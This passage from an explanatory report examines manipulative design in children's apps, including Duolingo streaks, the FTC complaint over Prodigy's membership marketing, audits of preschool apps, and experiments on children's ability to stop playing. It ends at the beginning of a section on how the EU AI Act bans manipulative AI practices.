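Experiments support part of this as well. The marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alix Barasch have studied how people respond to records of their own streaks. According to a summary by the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), where Barasch works, one of their conclusions is that a streak may be worth as much to people as the activity it counts. Its example is a man in a bar who went to a back room and did seven minutes of push-ups to save his workout streak before ordering another round. Keeping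 the streak had plainly become his goal, though he still did the exercise.

Interviews can show how children feel about leaving an app, which logs of completed lessons don't record. They can't establish how common the feeling is, because families who agree to discuss Duolingo may have stronger views than those who don't. They also can't show that the streak caused it, since some children feel just as guilty about missing piano practice. A child interviewed alongside a parent may give the answer the parent wants. If a child says she only does it for the streak, researchers would still need a language test to find out whether she has stopped learning. Duolingo could investigate the streak's effect on learning fairly easily by hiding the counter from a random group of consenting families and testing everyone's Spanish six months later.

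### The case for habit

Learning a language takes years of frequent practice, and few people enjoy all of it. Boykis admits that one recurring notification makes her feel "super guilty every time", yet she defends the system. After a month away from Italian, she had forgotten the difference between *la pasta* and *il pasto*. Duolingo earns revenue when she returns, but she also wants to return to keep up her Italian, so she regards the reminders as helping her. This defence is strong for an adult who chose the language and can delete the app, but weaker for a child whose parent chose it. Still, children need regular practice too, and parents have always nagged them about it.

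The defence assumes that daily use produces learning. Brincat (2026) says in *Can apps really make you fluent in another language?* that the owl can get people to practise but can't replace talking to a person. According to the Substack writer maruamru777, Duolingo's page on effectiveness cites research on test performance, study time and comparisons with university courses, but such studies come from an interested party and can't show that every course works for every learner. The same writer describes an independent trial from 2025 that randomly assigned Chinese university students to Duolingo-style reading practice or to a comparison group. Both groups improved by similar amounts, and the gamified group gained no more confidence in reading than the other. Even if a trial showed that the lessons worked, it wouldn't show whether the streak had added anything.

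Silverman and Barasch come closer to that question. In online experiments with language exercises and with word and number games, they found that people kept going more when the screen highlighted an unbroken streak than when it highlighted a broken one. The unbroken streak may have encouraged people, or the broken one may have discouraged them, and a designer needs to know which.

The best evidence on children comes from Peru. Aulagnon and colleagues worked with Conecta Ideas, a free maths app that offered pupils in grades 4 to 6 a set of 30 exercises each week. They randomly divided 60,000 pupils into four groups for six weeks of the 2022 summer holiday. One group got no messages, and another got a general reminder every Monday. The other two got the Monday reminder and a second message on Thursday afternoon. For one of them, the second message was about the pupil's streak of completed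 weekly sets. For the other, it was a personal note that encouraged pupils who hadn't finished and congratulated those who had. In the table, the figures for the three groups that got messages are the no-message group's results plus the estimated effects.

| Messages | Used the app at least once | Share of weeks used, among those who did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 32% |
| General reminder | 6.7% | 34% |
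| Personal note | 9.1% | 39% |
| Streak message | 8.1% | 41% |

The two messages raised use by about the same amount overall, though the personal note was better at getting children to start and the streak message at keeping them going. About 1.5% of pupils in the streak group used the app for four weeks running, compared with 0.5% of those who got no messages. Aulagnon and colleagues also tested whether a broken streak discouraged children, which would have led to longer absences than in the personal-note group, and found no sign that it did.

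On a maths test the following week, pupils who received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who received no messages. Only 1,503 of the 60,000 pupils took the test, and the streak group's advantage over the groups that received the other two kinds of message was too small to distinguish from chance. The results reasonably suggest that reminders helped the keener pupils learn, but they provide little evidence that the streak helped more than an encouraging note would have.

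These results support a much gentler design than Duolingo's. The Peruvian streak counted weeks, and a week counted only if the child had finished a set of maths problems. Children received no messages at bedtime. Nobody could build a streak of more than a few weeks during the experiment, so the finding about discouragement is weak evidence about a child who loses a 200-day streak.

The study also offers only limited evidence on whether children would keep practising without a streak, because Aulagnon and colleagues could not follow pupils after the experiment. In the week of the test, when every group received the same two invitations, pupils from the streak group were 0.7 percentage points more likely to turn up, on a base of 2.3%. This may suggest that they had formed a habit, but the evidence covers only one week.

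### Making a streak easier to leave

The second streak freeze made it easier to miss a day without losing a streak, and it also raised use. At least in that instance, the company did not have to choose between leniency and use. Streak researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, recommend even more leniency. Companies could measure streaks in weeks instead of days, let several kinds of activity count, and let people repair a broken streak. They could also accept part of the blame for the break, since people otherwise tend to blame themselves. The researchers caution that a streak that is too easy to keep stops motivating people.

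Duolingo could make a few other small changes for children. The app could grant freezes automatically, without charging gems. It could show the total number of days practised, which never falls, alongside or instead of the streak. A points boost could start only when the child next chooses to begin a lesson. Reminders could stop in the early evening and leave out the disappointed owl. Some of these changes would probably reduce daily use a little, so they are a practical test of the duty of loyalty discussed earlier.

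Khan Academy has tried two kinds of streak and dropped one, a daily streak, in January 2021. It explained in *Streaks are going away on January 4, 2021* that over 99% of learners did not use the feature regularly and that it was hard to maintain. Some learners and teachers had also complained that the streak was demotivating, especially when illness or a lost internet connection broke it.

Khan Academy's replacement streak counts weeks, and a week counts only if the learner brings at least one skill to the level the site calls Proficient. *Introducing Streaks and Levels!* explains that the team considered letting people renew a streak by watching a video or attempting an exercise, but wanted each week to represent meaningful learning. This design addresses both problems that Kuo and colleagues describe, because a child can take most evenings off without losing her streak but has to learn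 something each week to keep it.

The design may be easier to change than the culture around it. Six months later, Khan Academy's *Keeping your streak alive* celebrated half a million students who had kept their streaks going in a single week. It praised "daily study habits" and encouraged families to turn on streak reminders and hold streak competitions. It also recommended a rule of "no zero days" and said that a single practice problem is enough to keep the streak alive, although under the site's weekly rule one problem usually wouldn't be enough.

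## Selling to pupils through a maths game: Prodigy

Prodigy is a maths game for pupils in grades 1 to 8, made by the Toronto company Prodigy Education. Many children start playing because a teacher assigns it, whereas most people on Duolingo chose the app themselves. The game is free for schools, and the company sells memberships to families whose children play at home.

In February 2021, 22 groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, to investigate Prodigy. Their complaint, the Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices* (2021), details how the game led pupils from a lesson to a purchase. Campaigners wrote it to persuade a regulator, so it presents the game at its worst. However, it includes screenshots, and Prodigy's own pages confirm several of the features it describes.

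### How the game works

The player is a wizard on an island where a villain who hates maths has closed the academy. She fights monsters by casting spells, and has to answer a question like those in a standardised test to cast each one. Winning earns her coins, clothes and stars, and the stars raise her "wizard level". She can also rescue defeated monsters and keep them as pets. The company says the software offers harder material or repeats topics a child finds difficult. Teachers can see how many questions each pupil answers and how well.

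Much of the game has nothing to do with maths. Players can shop for hairstyles, rearrange a house, and read a feed of what other players have earned or bought. Fairplay's *7 reasons to say no to Prodigy*, a page by the same campaign under its later name, describes an eight-year-old who spent almost an entire session shopping, digging for bones and looking at her pets.

A paid membership adds exclusive clothes, pets and areas. According to the complaint, it also gives a member a higher wizard level than a non-member who answers as many questions correctly. A classmate who sees that level can't tell how much of it is due to the membership.

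### From the lesson to the sale

The school version did not advertise memberships, but it showed pupils things they couldn't have at school. The table lists the responses for a child without a membership, as documented in the complaint.

| What the child tried | Response at school | Response at home |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuing more than ten pets | Play at home to find out how | Ask a parent to buy a membership |
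| Evolving a pet | Play at home | Ask a parent to buy a membership |
| Entering a members' area | Play at home and ask a parent how to unlock it | Still locked, with an offer of membership |

Pupils in class could also see a prize wheel, with a message telling them to come back after 4 p.m. to spin it. A child who did so left the version her teacher knew for the home version, which sold memberships. The message didn't mention money, so a teacher would have little reason to think of it as advertising. Some teachers also sent pupils to the home version by setting Prodigy as homework, and the company encouraged teachers to promote play at home. Even before the pandemic, children in one of the company's own studies answered 41% of their questions in the home version.

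At home, the game often offered the child a membership. After a battle, she could choose between a sparkling treasure chest and a plain wooden one. If she clicked the sparkling chest without a membership, she saw an advertisement and could open only the wooden one unless her family upgraded. The game also showed her a message that members get more stars. If her parents paid, she could use her new clothes and spells at school. Members' characters rode on clouds while other children's walked in the dirt, so one family's purchase advertised memberships to the rest of the class.

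These features fit different accounts of manipulation. The prize wheel is closest to hidden influence, because neither the pupil nor the teacher can easily see what the 4 p.m. message is for. The treasure chests fit Noggle's account better, since the child believes she has a choice of prizes when only one is available. The clouds work through envy and embarrassment and involve nothing hidden or false, so they count as manipulation mainly on accounts that include pressure.

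### Sixteen advertisements and four problems

In the complaint's best-known figure, Fairplay counted 16 different advertisements for membership and only four maths problems in 19 minutes of play in the free home version. The sample is very small, and Fairplay elsewhere refers to four battles rather than four problems, though a battle may contain several questions. The complaint also estimates that 888 questions would take 30 to 40 hours of play. At that pace a child would answer seven to nine questions in 19 minutes, so this session probably contained less maths than usual. Even so, advertisements appeared nearly once a minute in a game that a school may have set as homework.

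A year's membership cost $59.88 if a family paid all at once, or $107.40 in monthly instalments. Prodigy had told teachers that the game was free and always would be. Schools did pay nothing, and the company offered the same maths to children without memberships, so the complaint goes too far in calling Prodigy's claim false. Its better argument is that teachers saw a version without advertisements, so they didn't know pupils would see advertisements at home.

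The company disputed all this. In *Popular Interactive Math Game Prodigy Is Target of Complaint* (Klein, 2021), its spokesman James Bigg said that the game mentioned memberships only occasionally and didn't pressure anyone to upgrade. He added that it carried no outside advertising and that without memberships the company would have to charge everyone. In Axios' *Kids' online math game criticized by watchdogs*, the company described memberships as intended for use outside school, although membership benefits also appeared in lessons.

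Bigg also said that 95% of players used the free version. At that rate, an average class of 25 would have about one paying member. This weakens the complaint's claim that Prodigy divides a class into two groups, though one visible member may be enough to make the others ask their parents for a membership. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University visited two schools that used the game and found that memberships were the pupils' most prominent concern at one of them.

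### Whether children learn from it

Prodigy told parents it had proof that the game worked, citing the Johns Hopkins study, which it had paid for. The complaint quotes the same study against the company. The study found a statistically significant but "quite small" link between use of the game and scores on a state test, and estimated that a child would have to answer 888 questions to gain one point.

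According to the complaint, the researchers found a significant link for play at school but not at home. NEPC's *Malicious Math Games* (2021), a critical newsletter that rounds the figure to almost a thousand questions, attributes the gain to home play, probably by mistake. The difference matters because Prodigy sold memberships through the home version, not the school version.

Bigg told Klein that the report was overwhelmingly supportive and pointed to its conclusion that Prodigy "appears to positively relate to student achievement". Both sides are describing the same small association. This association doesn't prove that answering 888 questions would cause a one-point gain, because keener pupils may both answer more questions and score higher. A one-point gain is also hard to interpret without knowing the test's scale.

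In classrooms, the researchers saw that pupils who kept answering wrongly could still explore and fight battles. The game often repeated questions these pupils had got wrong, after they had seen the answers. A child who gets such a question right the second time may only be remembering the answer. Bigg said the company had since added hints, video lessons and a chance for pupils to correct their mistakes.

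The company's newer studies also don't establish whether the game caused the higher scores. Prodigy's *Texas Grade 3 Efficacy Report White Paper* (2025) found that schools with heavy use did better than the state average. Heavy use meant that at least half of a school's third-graders answered ten or more questions a month and its pupils averaged over 200 questions each. These schools may be better organised in other ways. Prodigy (2022) reports that in an Iowa school district, each extra hour that fifth- and sixth-graders spent answering questions was associated with a test score 0.73 points higher. That is far more than one point for 30 to 40 hours, but the tests may use different scales, and keener pupils may have spent more time answering questions.

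A randomised trial would deal with this problem. *Evaluating Feasibility and Effectiveness of Computerized Mathematic Training*, a registry entry from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, describes a completed trial of Prodigy in Knox County schools. The trial's main outcome was growth in maths attainment over a school year. On its research page, Prodigy promotes results from several other states but does not mention this trial.

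Prodigy also told parents that members master more skills, but told school administrators that membership had "absolutely no impact on Prodigy's educational quality". Both statements could be true if members get the same lessons and just play more. Hegwood (2025) makes this argument in *Is a Prodigy Membership Worth It*, a post on the company's blog, claiming that "more time spent playing equals more time spent learning". That assumption is weak because a child can spend most of a session shopping in the game. The Tennessee trial of Khan Academy is another reason to count mastered skills instead of minutes.

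### The FTC's response and the game in 2026

A week after the complaint, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Kathy Castor also wrote to the FTC, urging it to investigate (Office of Senator Markey, 2021). The FTC confirmed to Klein that it had received the complaint but would not say more. It appears to have taken no public action against Prodigy since then. FTC investigations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it investigated and dropped the matter or never investigated. Shine (2021), the parent who first alerted the campaign, reports in *Prodigy* that her daughter's school district did act, blocking the game in late March 2021.

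In October 2026, Prodigy sold three levels of membership for $58.95, $88.95 and $118.95 a year. Members collect two or three times as many rewards from one part of the game and can use gear that other players can't. They also earn Magicoin, a virtual currency for evolving pets. According to Hegwood, free players could still keep a team of only ten pets in 2025, the same limit that had led pupils to ask their parents about membership in 2021.

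In 2021 the company told parents that all educational content was free for children forever. Maths and English are still free, but studying science in the game now requires one of the two most expensive memberships. The membership page describes what families can buy, not the school version, so it is unclear whether pupils still see the 4 p.m. message.

### Deception, unfairness and ABCmouse

American law bans both deceptive and unfair business practices, and the FTC applies a separate test to each. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. Leaving something out can be as deceptive as saying something false. A company that advertises proof of its claims must have the kind of proof it advertises.

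A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The complaint accuses Prodigy of deception over the word "free" and over its learning claims. It challenges the pressure on children as an unfair practice, but each condition for unfairness is open to dispute. The alleged injury is partly a fee that parents agreed to pay and partly a child's sense of inferiority, which is real but hard to measure. Parents can avoid the fee by refusing to pay it. The campaign answers that a child can't avoid a game her school assigns, and that parents who refuse have to put up with nagging.

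The complaint also alleges that Prodigy's marketing has no benefit to weigh against the harm. The company would reply that memberships pay for millions of children's free practice. But if Prodigy could also cover its costs by advertising memberships only to parents, the free practice would not justify the treasure chests.

The FTC had a much easier case against ABCmouse, which is for children aged two to eight. The FTC (2020) alleged that from 2015 until at least 2018 the company behind it, Age of Learning, sold 12-month memberships for $59.95 without adequately telling parents that they would renew indefinitely. It also alleged that the company promised "Easy Cancellation", but that parents who called or wrote to cancel faced a long and confusing process, and some who completed it later found new charges. According to company records, hundreds of thousands of people had visited the cancellation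 pages and remained subscribed. Age of Learning paid the $10 million and agreed to explain its terms before taking billing details, get informed consent, and make cancelling simple.

The unfairness test suits this kind of conduct. The injury was financial, and the company's own records could help measure it. Parents couldn't avoid charges they didn't know about, and hidden renewal terms bring consumers no obvious benefit. The FTC never had to decide what a four-year-old understood or felt, and it could write a clear remedy.

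To prove that Prodigy's pressure on children was unfair, the FTC would need to know how often the advertisements led children to ask for a membership and how often parents gave in. It might learn this from the company's logs and a survey of families, but that would take far more work than reading renewal terms. The FTC would then have to decide how much selling to a seven-year-old is too much. On this question, the complaint cites the guidelines of the Children's Advertising Review Unit, under which advertisers should not urge children to ask their parents to buy things or suggest that a product will make other children accept them. These guidelines are part of an industry self-regulation programme, so breaking them is not in itself illegal.

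The FTC does pursue companies that serve schools when a specific law protects children. Human Rights Watch's *US Sues Online Learning Company Over Students Data Privacy* (2023) reports that the US government sued Edmodo, an online learning platform, in May 2023. The FTC complaint alleged numerous violations of the federal rule on collecting children's data online. That rule gave the agency a more definite standard to enforce than a general ban on unfairness.

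Parents' consent also makes it harder to punish companies for pressuring children. A mother who buys a Prodigy membership knows the price and agrees to pay it, even if she does so because her daughter has asked every evening for a week. In 2026 Prodigy tells buyers that memberships renew automatically and lets them cancel with a button. These measures appear to address the main problems in the ABCmouse case, but children still see the locked gear and extra rewards. The FTC has never explained why it took no public action on Prodigy, so these explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

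### The suit over Roblox and Fortnite

Families can also sue companies themselves. In September 2026, a Florida teenager sued the gaming platforms Roblox and Fortnite in federal court in California. According to Law360's *Roblox, Fortnite Not Actually Classroom-Safe, Student Says*, he alleges that they were marketed as educational and safe for children, even in classrooms, but that his gaming addiction harmed his school performance. Some schools do use Roblox. Education Week (2023) described a Roblox game about the immune system that was about to become part of a biomedical programme with 150,000 high-school participants.

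An Alabama mother made similar claims in a lawsuit in April 2026 on behalf of her ten-year-old son. She compares the games' unpredictable rewards to casino techniques and accuses the companies of promoting the games in schools without parents' knowledge, according to *Gaming Addiction Litigation* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm expects the companies to argue that parents are responsible for supervising their children. The claim about educational marketing helps answer that argument, since parents have less reason to limit a game that seems to be schoolwork.

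Both suits allege more serious harm than the Prodigy complaint does, so they have more to prove. A boy's grades alone won't show whether he is doing badly at school because he plays too much or playing more because school was already going badly.

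## What audits of children's apps have found

The complaint against Prodigy describes one game, which campaigners noticed because a parent objected to it. To learn how common such features are, researchers audit apps. They choose the apps by a rule, play each one, and record which features on a fixed list appear.

### Four kinds of pressure on preschoolers

In a University of Michigan study, *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022) examined the apps that 160 children aged 3 to 5 used most. Each child had their own phone or tablet, so the records did not include use by a parent or sibling. The researchers took up to three apps per child, for a total of 133 different apps. Two adults played each app for 10 to 15 minutes, completing several levels and opening every page they could reach, including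 the shop.

Eight of the 11 items on the checklist came from four types of design, each of which could be used either to keep the child playing or to sell something.

| Type | Example | Apps using it to prolong play | Apps using it to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from characters | Talking Tom asks a player who declines the next level whether she wants to give up | 25% | 19% |
| Time pressure | A character begs to be saved, with four seconds left | 17% | 11% |
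| Navigation limits | After a race, the only button leads to the next race | 46% | 37% |
| Lures | A free gift for each day the child comes back | 45% | 46% |

The other three items covered advertising. In 22% of apps, an advertisement stayed up for more than 20 seconds, pressed the child to play with it or led to the app store. In 18%, an advertisement appeared just as the player tried to leave or turned down a purchase. About 17% of apps gave the player game items for watching advertisements.

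Overall, four in five apps had at least one of the 11 features, and 26 apps had none. The median app had two.

Radesky and colleagues counted a feature as manipulative if it was meant to make money and either was unsuitable for the child's age or reduced the child's autonomy. The first condition is close to the view, discussed earlier, that manipulation depends on who benefits. The coders had to infer a feature's purpose from what was on the screen.

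The coders agreed well, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.90. Kappa measures agreement after accounting for chance, and a value of 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if two coders agree on 94% of apps and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.80. A high kappa means that trained people apply the checklist in the same way, but not that the checklist is right. Two coders can agree perfectly that a sticker is a lure without knowing whether it affects what children do.

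Counting children instead of apps changes the results. Characters pressured the player to keep going in only 25% of apps, but 71% of the children used at least one of those apps. If each child had used three apps picked at random from the list, the figure would have been about 57%, so this kind of pressure was probably concentrated in apps that many of the children used. Advertising pressure showed the opposite pattern, appearing in 32% of apps but reaching only 34% of children.

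The study also found a link between manipulative features and family disadvantage. Children whose participating parent had no four-year degree used apps with a median of 3.7 manipulative features, compared with 3.0 for the others. Lower income was weakly correlated with more pressure to buy (−0.18), but the other kinds of pressure did not vary with income. Radesky and colleagues call these results exploratory. Only 10 of the 160 parents had stopped at high school or earlier, so the comparison is mostly between parents with some college education and parents with degrees, and it provides little evidence about the poorest families.

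### Two newer audits

Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues (2025), in *Playful but Persuasive*, looked at 20 free apps in German-speaking countries. Each had at least 50 million downloads, an age rating of 4 and up, and Google's "Teacher Approved" badge, which means a panel of teachers and child-development experts has reviewed the app. Two researchers separately played each app for an hour while imitating a four-year-old. They tapped whatever stood out most, accepted every offer without thinking, and treated advertisements as part of the game.

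They classified what they saw using a scheme by design researcher Colin Gray and colleagues that merges ten earlier lists into five families. The table shows how many of the 20 apps had at least one example from each family.

| Family | What it involves | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Making some choices easier to see or more appealing than others | 20 |
| Sneaking | Hiding or disguising information | 18 |
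| Obstruction | Making a task harder than it needs to be | 14 |
| Forced action | Requiring something extra before the user can go on | 11 |
| Social engineering | Using social norms and common biases | 8 |

The apps averaged nearly six different patterns each. In a typical case of sneaking, a gift icon played an advertisement when the researcher tapped it. This is more clearly deceptive than most of the Michigan examples, because a child who taps the icon expects a gift and gets an advertisement.

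Krahl and colleagues saw 500 advertisements in 40 hours of play, or about one every five minutes. Most could not be skipped straight away, and one promoted a "nude scanner" app and contained explicit images. The count depends partly on the method, since a child who ignored the gift icons would have seen fewer advertisements. It also varied widely between apps, with 108 in a virtual-pet game and none in two others.

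An Australian team, O'Donnell, Klarkowski and colleagues (2026), applied the same scheme to apps for children aged 5 to 8 in *From playful to manipulative* and got a lower figure. Fifteen of the 20 apps had at least one deceptive pattern and some had as many as six, according to Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where several of the researchers work. The team also saw parental controls that looked easy for children to bypass. Daniel Johnson, one of the researchers, found the other five apps somewhat encouraging, saying they showed that an app can succeed without these patterns.

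### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Apps | What counted | Apps with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radesky and colleagues | 133, ages 3–5, mostly free | 11 features that serve sales, advertising or longer play | 80% |
| O'Donnell and colleagues | 20, ages 5–8, free and paid | Gray's scheme | 75% |
| Krahl and colleagues | 20, ages 4 and up, all free | Gray's scheme | 100% |

Some of the difference could be chance. If the 20 Australian apps were a random sample, 15 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%, so that audit is consistent with the Michigan one. The German result is harder to explain by chance, but those apps were all free, and the researchers examined each one for two hours instead of about 15 minutes. Longer observation can only add to the patterns found. Krahl and colleagues noticed that many apps were pleasant at first and became pushier as play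 went on.

Every audit that compared free and paid apps found manipulative features or advertising to be more common in the free ones. In the Michigan sample, free apps had a median of three manipulative features and paid apps had one. *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) found at least one type of advertising in all the free apps and 88% of the paid ones.

Mallawaarachchi, Tieppo and colleagues (2023), in *Persuasive design-related motivators, ability factors and prompts in early childhood apps*, coded 132 popular apps and found that prompts, such as pop-up advertisements and offers to buy, were more common in free apps than in paid ones. Free and paid apps did not differ in the other features, which included rewards and repetition. A parent who pays for an app may therefore avoid the advertisements and offers but still have a child who doesn't want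 to stop.

An audit's results depend at least as much on its checklist as on the price of the apps. The 2023 audit used a general model of persuasion, so it also recorded bright colours, music, help with the game and repeated tasks. Almost any app for a three-year-old would have some of these, and small children often learn through repetition. The audit measured persuasive design, which is broader than manipulation, so treating the two as the same would make manipulation look alarmingly common.

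For *Gameplay or Gametrap?*, Alsheail and Gerling (2025) played five Nintendo Switch games for several hours a day over a week and found deceptive patterns in all of them. Their list of patterns was broad. It included collecting coins in Mario Kart to unlock new karts and having put time and effort into a game, criteria that would also make a sticker album deceptive. The list also included a more troubling feature, the lack of automatic saving, which means that a child who stops when a parent calls can lose progress.

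The effect of age is harder to assess because no audit used the same checklist to compare the same type of app for younger and older children. *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (Hassan and Assal, 2026) applied one scheme to 30 apps for teenagers, adults and older people. Entertainment apps had significantly more deceptive patterns than apps in other categories, such as music and books. App type may also explain some of the differences between the audits of children's apps, since pet games and learning apps make money differently.

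Hassan and Assal also describe two earlier audits of apps for general users, one of English-language apps and one of Japanese apps. Each found at least one deceptive pattern in 95% of apps, but apps averaged 7.4 patterns in the first audit and 3.9 in the second. When nearly every app has at least one pattern, the number and type of patterns are more useful to a parent or regulator than the share of apps that have any.

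### Apps labelled educational

In the Michigan audit, educational apps had significantly fewer manipulative features than apps for general audiences, as did e-books and games designed for young children. Apps from PBS KIDS, the children's service of the American public broadcaster, had none except videos that played automatically. PBS KIDS has less reason to use these features because it doesn't depend on selling things to preschoolers.

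Some learning apps still used them. Todo Math showed a character with a large tear in its eye while inviting the child to start a free trial. *3 ways app developers keep kids glued to the screen*, an article in The Conversation by the researchers behind the 2023 audit, describes Hello Kitty looking sadly at a box of food that opens only in the paid version. Like the fox in the bedtime reminder, both characters appeal to a child's pity, but their purpose is to make a sale.

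Meyer and colleagues found that advertising was about as common in apps labelled educational as in other apps. This is consistent with the Michigan result because the two studies used different measures. In Meyer's study, 95% of all apps had advertising, which left little room for categories to differ, whereas the Michigan researchers compared how many features each app had.

In the 2023 audit, apps with Google's Teacher Approved badge had less advertising than other apps and relied less on fear to motivate children. But every app in the German audit had the badge. According to Krahl and colleagues, Google's review covers whether an app suits the child's age, how well it is designed and whether its advertising is appropriate, but does not explicitly cover deceptive design. A parent can reasonably take the badge as a sign that an app is better than average, but not that it is free of manipulation.

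*Learning apps at home prepare children for school* concludes that an app with no manipulative features may still teach nothing, and that few of the apps on sale have been tested to see whether they work. It adds that even the most downloaded apps score poorly for quality on average. It cites a 2021 study by Meyer, Zosh and colleagues, *How educational are 'educational' apps for young children?*, which rated apps against four "pillars" of learning proposed by the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and her colleagues: the child should be mentally active, engaged, learning something meaningful and interacting with other people.

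"Engaged" here means paying attention to the material, not using the app a lot. A pop-up offer in the middle of a counting task may keep a child in the app longer but distract her from the numbers. The same feature can therefore make an app both manipulative and worse at teaching. However, the pillars rate an app's design, so a low score gives reason to doubt that the app teaches but doesn't measure what children learned from it.

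Researchers who build their own learning apps make different design choices. The apps in *Digital Compensation?*, a 2026 study of literacy and numeracy apps for preschoolers, had no background music, flashing pictures or pop-ups. They still cheered correct answers and awarded stars, with more stars for fewer mistakes. The Michigan checklist would probably not count these stars as manipulative, because they aren't meant to make money, but a broader checklist that includes badges would.

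None of these audits set out to sample the software that schools assign, such as Prodigy. The German sample consisted largely of pet games and pretend play. The figures of 75%, 80% and 100% are therefore good evidence about the apps young children use at home, but weak evidence about the software a seven-year-old uses in a maths lesson.

### What children notice

Interface interference is among the most common families of deceptive patterns in both of the newer audits, but children seldom seem to think of it. When Schäfer and colleagues asked pupils to redraw dialogs so that more people would accept, making the "accept" button stand out was especially popular with the 16- to 18-year-olds, but few of the 10- to 12-year-olds did it. The adolescents also ranked a dialog with a greyed-out refusal option as significantly more effective than a fair one, while the younger children's rankings showed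 no significant difference.

The younger children did see that hiding information works. Both groups ranked a dialog that hid information second, behind the countdown timer. The younger children may therefore understand that people accept when they can't find another choice, but not that a grey button can have a similar effect even when the other choice is visible.

Being suspicious isn't enough, because children can be suspicious of the wrong things. Schäfer and colleagues cite research in which children were also wary of harmless elements, including genuine warnings. Hassan and Assal summarise an earlier study by Schäfer's group, in which children called confusing cookie dialogs "fishy" or "weird" but had trouble working out what was wrong with them.

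Children may find a trick just as unpleasant when they recognise it. Krahl and colleagues cite interviews with children aged 7 to 14 about spending in games. The children often recognised deception, and felt more harmed because of it. They were all older than the children in the Michigan study, and preschoolers probably recognise much less deception.

### From features to behaviour

An audit can show that an app contains a manipulative feature, but not that the feature made a child stay longer. The Michigan researchers point out that general-audience apps had both the most manipulative features and some of the longest daily use. The features may have kept children playing, or the apps may have been more fun.

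Two experiments come closer to showing an effect. In *Effects of Persuasive App Design and Self-Regulation on Young Children’s Digital Disengagement*, Mallawaarachchi, Cliff and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 73 Australian children aged 3 to 5 to play one of three pet games. One was a PBS KIDS app with almost no persuasive design, and the other two were commercial apps with frequent rewards, prompts and offers to buy. According to Mallawaarachchi and Howard's *Why some children really struggle to switch off screens*, a researcher turned over a one-minute sand timer after six minutes and asked the child to come across the room when it ran out. A child who was still playing two minutes after the warning got a reminder, and a minute later the researcher turned off the iPad.

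Children with good self-regulation stopped playing about as easily with either type of game. Those with weaker self-regulation took longer to stop playing the commercial games and needed more help. Researchers had to turn off the iPad for 14% of the children who played commercial games and 3% of the others.

This is the best evidence that persuasive features make it harder for some young children to stop, but it is fragile. The pattern appeared on only one of the two measures of self-regulation, and dividing 73 children by game and by self-regulation leaves small groups. The games were also different products, so the commercial ones may have been harder to stop playing because they were better games. A cleaner study would A/B test a single game, with the rewards and prompts removed from one version.

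The second experiment concerned advertising. Fitton, MacKenzie and Read (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Monetization on Children's Experience With Mobile Games*, had 95 English children aged 9 to 11 play a simple bat-and-ball game for 15 minutes. One group saw no advertisements, another saw a pop-up after every round, and children in the third who did badly could watch a video to avoid dropping a level.

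The pop-up group spent 343 seconds actually playing, compared with 627 seconds for the group without advertisements. These children played about 29 rounds, and each pop-up lasted at least ten seconds, so the pop-ups took up roughly 290 seconds. That accounts for the difference in playing time, so the pop-ups did not necessarily make children want to play less.

In the video group, watching was optional, and children evidently chose to do it. Radesky and colleagues count rewards for watching advertisements as a form of pressure, yet these children rated the game at least as highly as the others did. Fitton and colleagues conclude that pop-ups made the experience worse and well-designed video advertisements did not, but the differences in the children's ratings were not statistically significant. The children had said beforehand that advertisements were what they disliked about mobile games.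 Those who watched the video may have considered it a fair trade, or just preferred it to losing a level.

Neither experiment tested software that adapts to the individual child, and audits seldom detect such adaptation. Krahl and colleagues saw advertisements that seemed to reflect a player's presumed tastes, but an hour of play gives an app little history to learn from. A coder who installed Duolingo, played for 15 minutes and deleted it would probably record that it sends notifications, but not how it chooses them for each learner. Auditors could detect more by running several test accounts for weeks, with one imitating a child who gives up after mistakes and another a child who never misses a day, and comparing what each receives.

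Audits also don't measure harm or how children feel about leaving an app, though the interviews with Duolingo families did explore those feelings. None of the audits or experiments followed children long enough to find out whether they lost sleep, spent their parents' money or learned less. The preschoolers who struggled to put down the commercial games lost a few minutes in a session that a researcher ended. At home, the extra time would depend on how often the child plays and whether an adult steps in.

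## How the EU AI Act classifies manipulative and emotion-reading systems

The European Union's AI Act covers only AI systems. Most of the features that those audits counted, such as a weeping character or a results page with only a "next race" button, work without AI, so the Act does not apply to them. It does cover software that learns how to influence a particular child, which the audits seldom detect.

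The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans certain practices. The Act also sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. The remaining systems face no specific rules. A maths app could fall into any of these groups, depending on what it does, who requires children to use it and what harm it causes.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidelines on how it interprets them. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still the best indication of how regulators will treat a children's app, because the Commission wrote them partly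 for the national authorities that enforce the bans.

### The conditions for a ban

Two of the bans concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques used on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The table follows the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which divide each ban into four conditions.

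| Condition | Article 5(1)(a), manipulative techniques | Article 5(1)(b), exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | The same |
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
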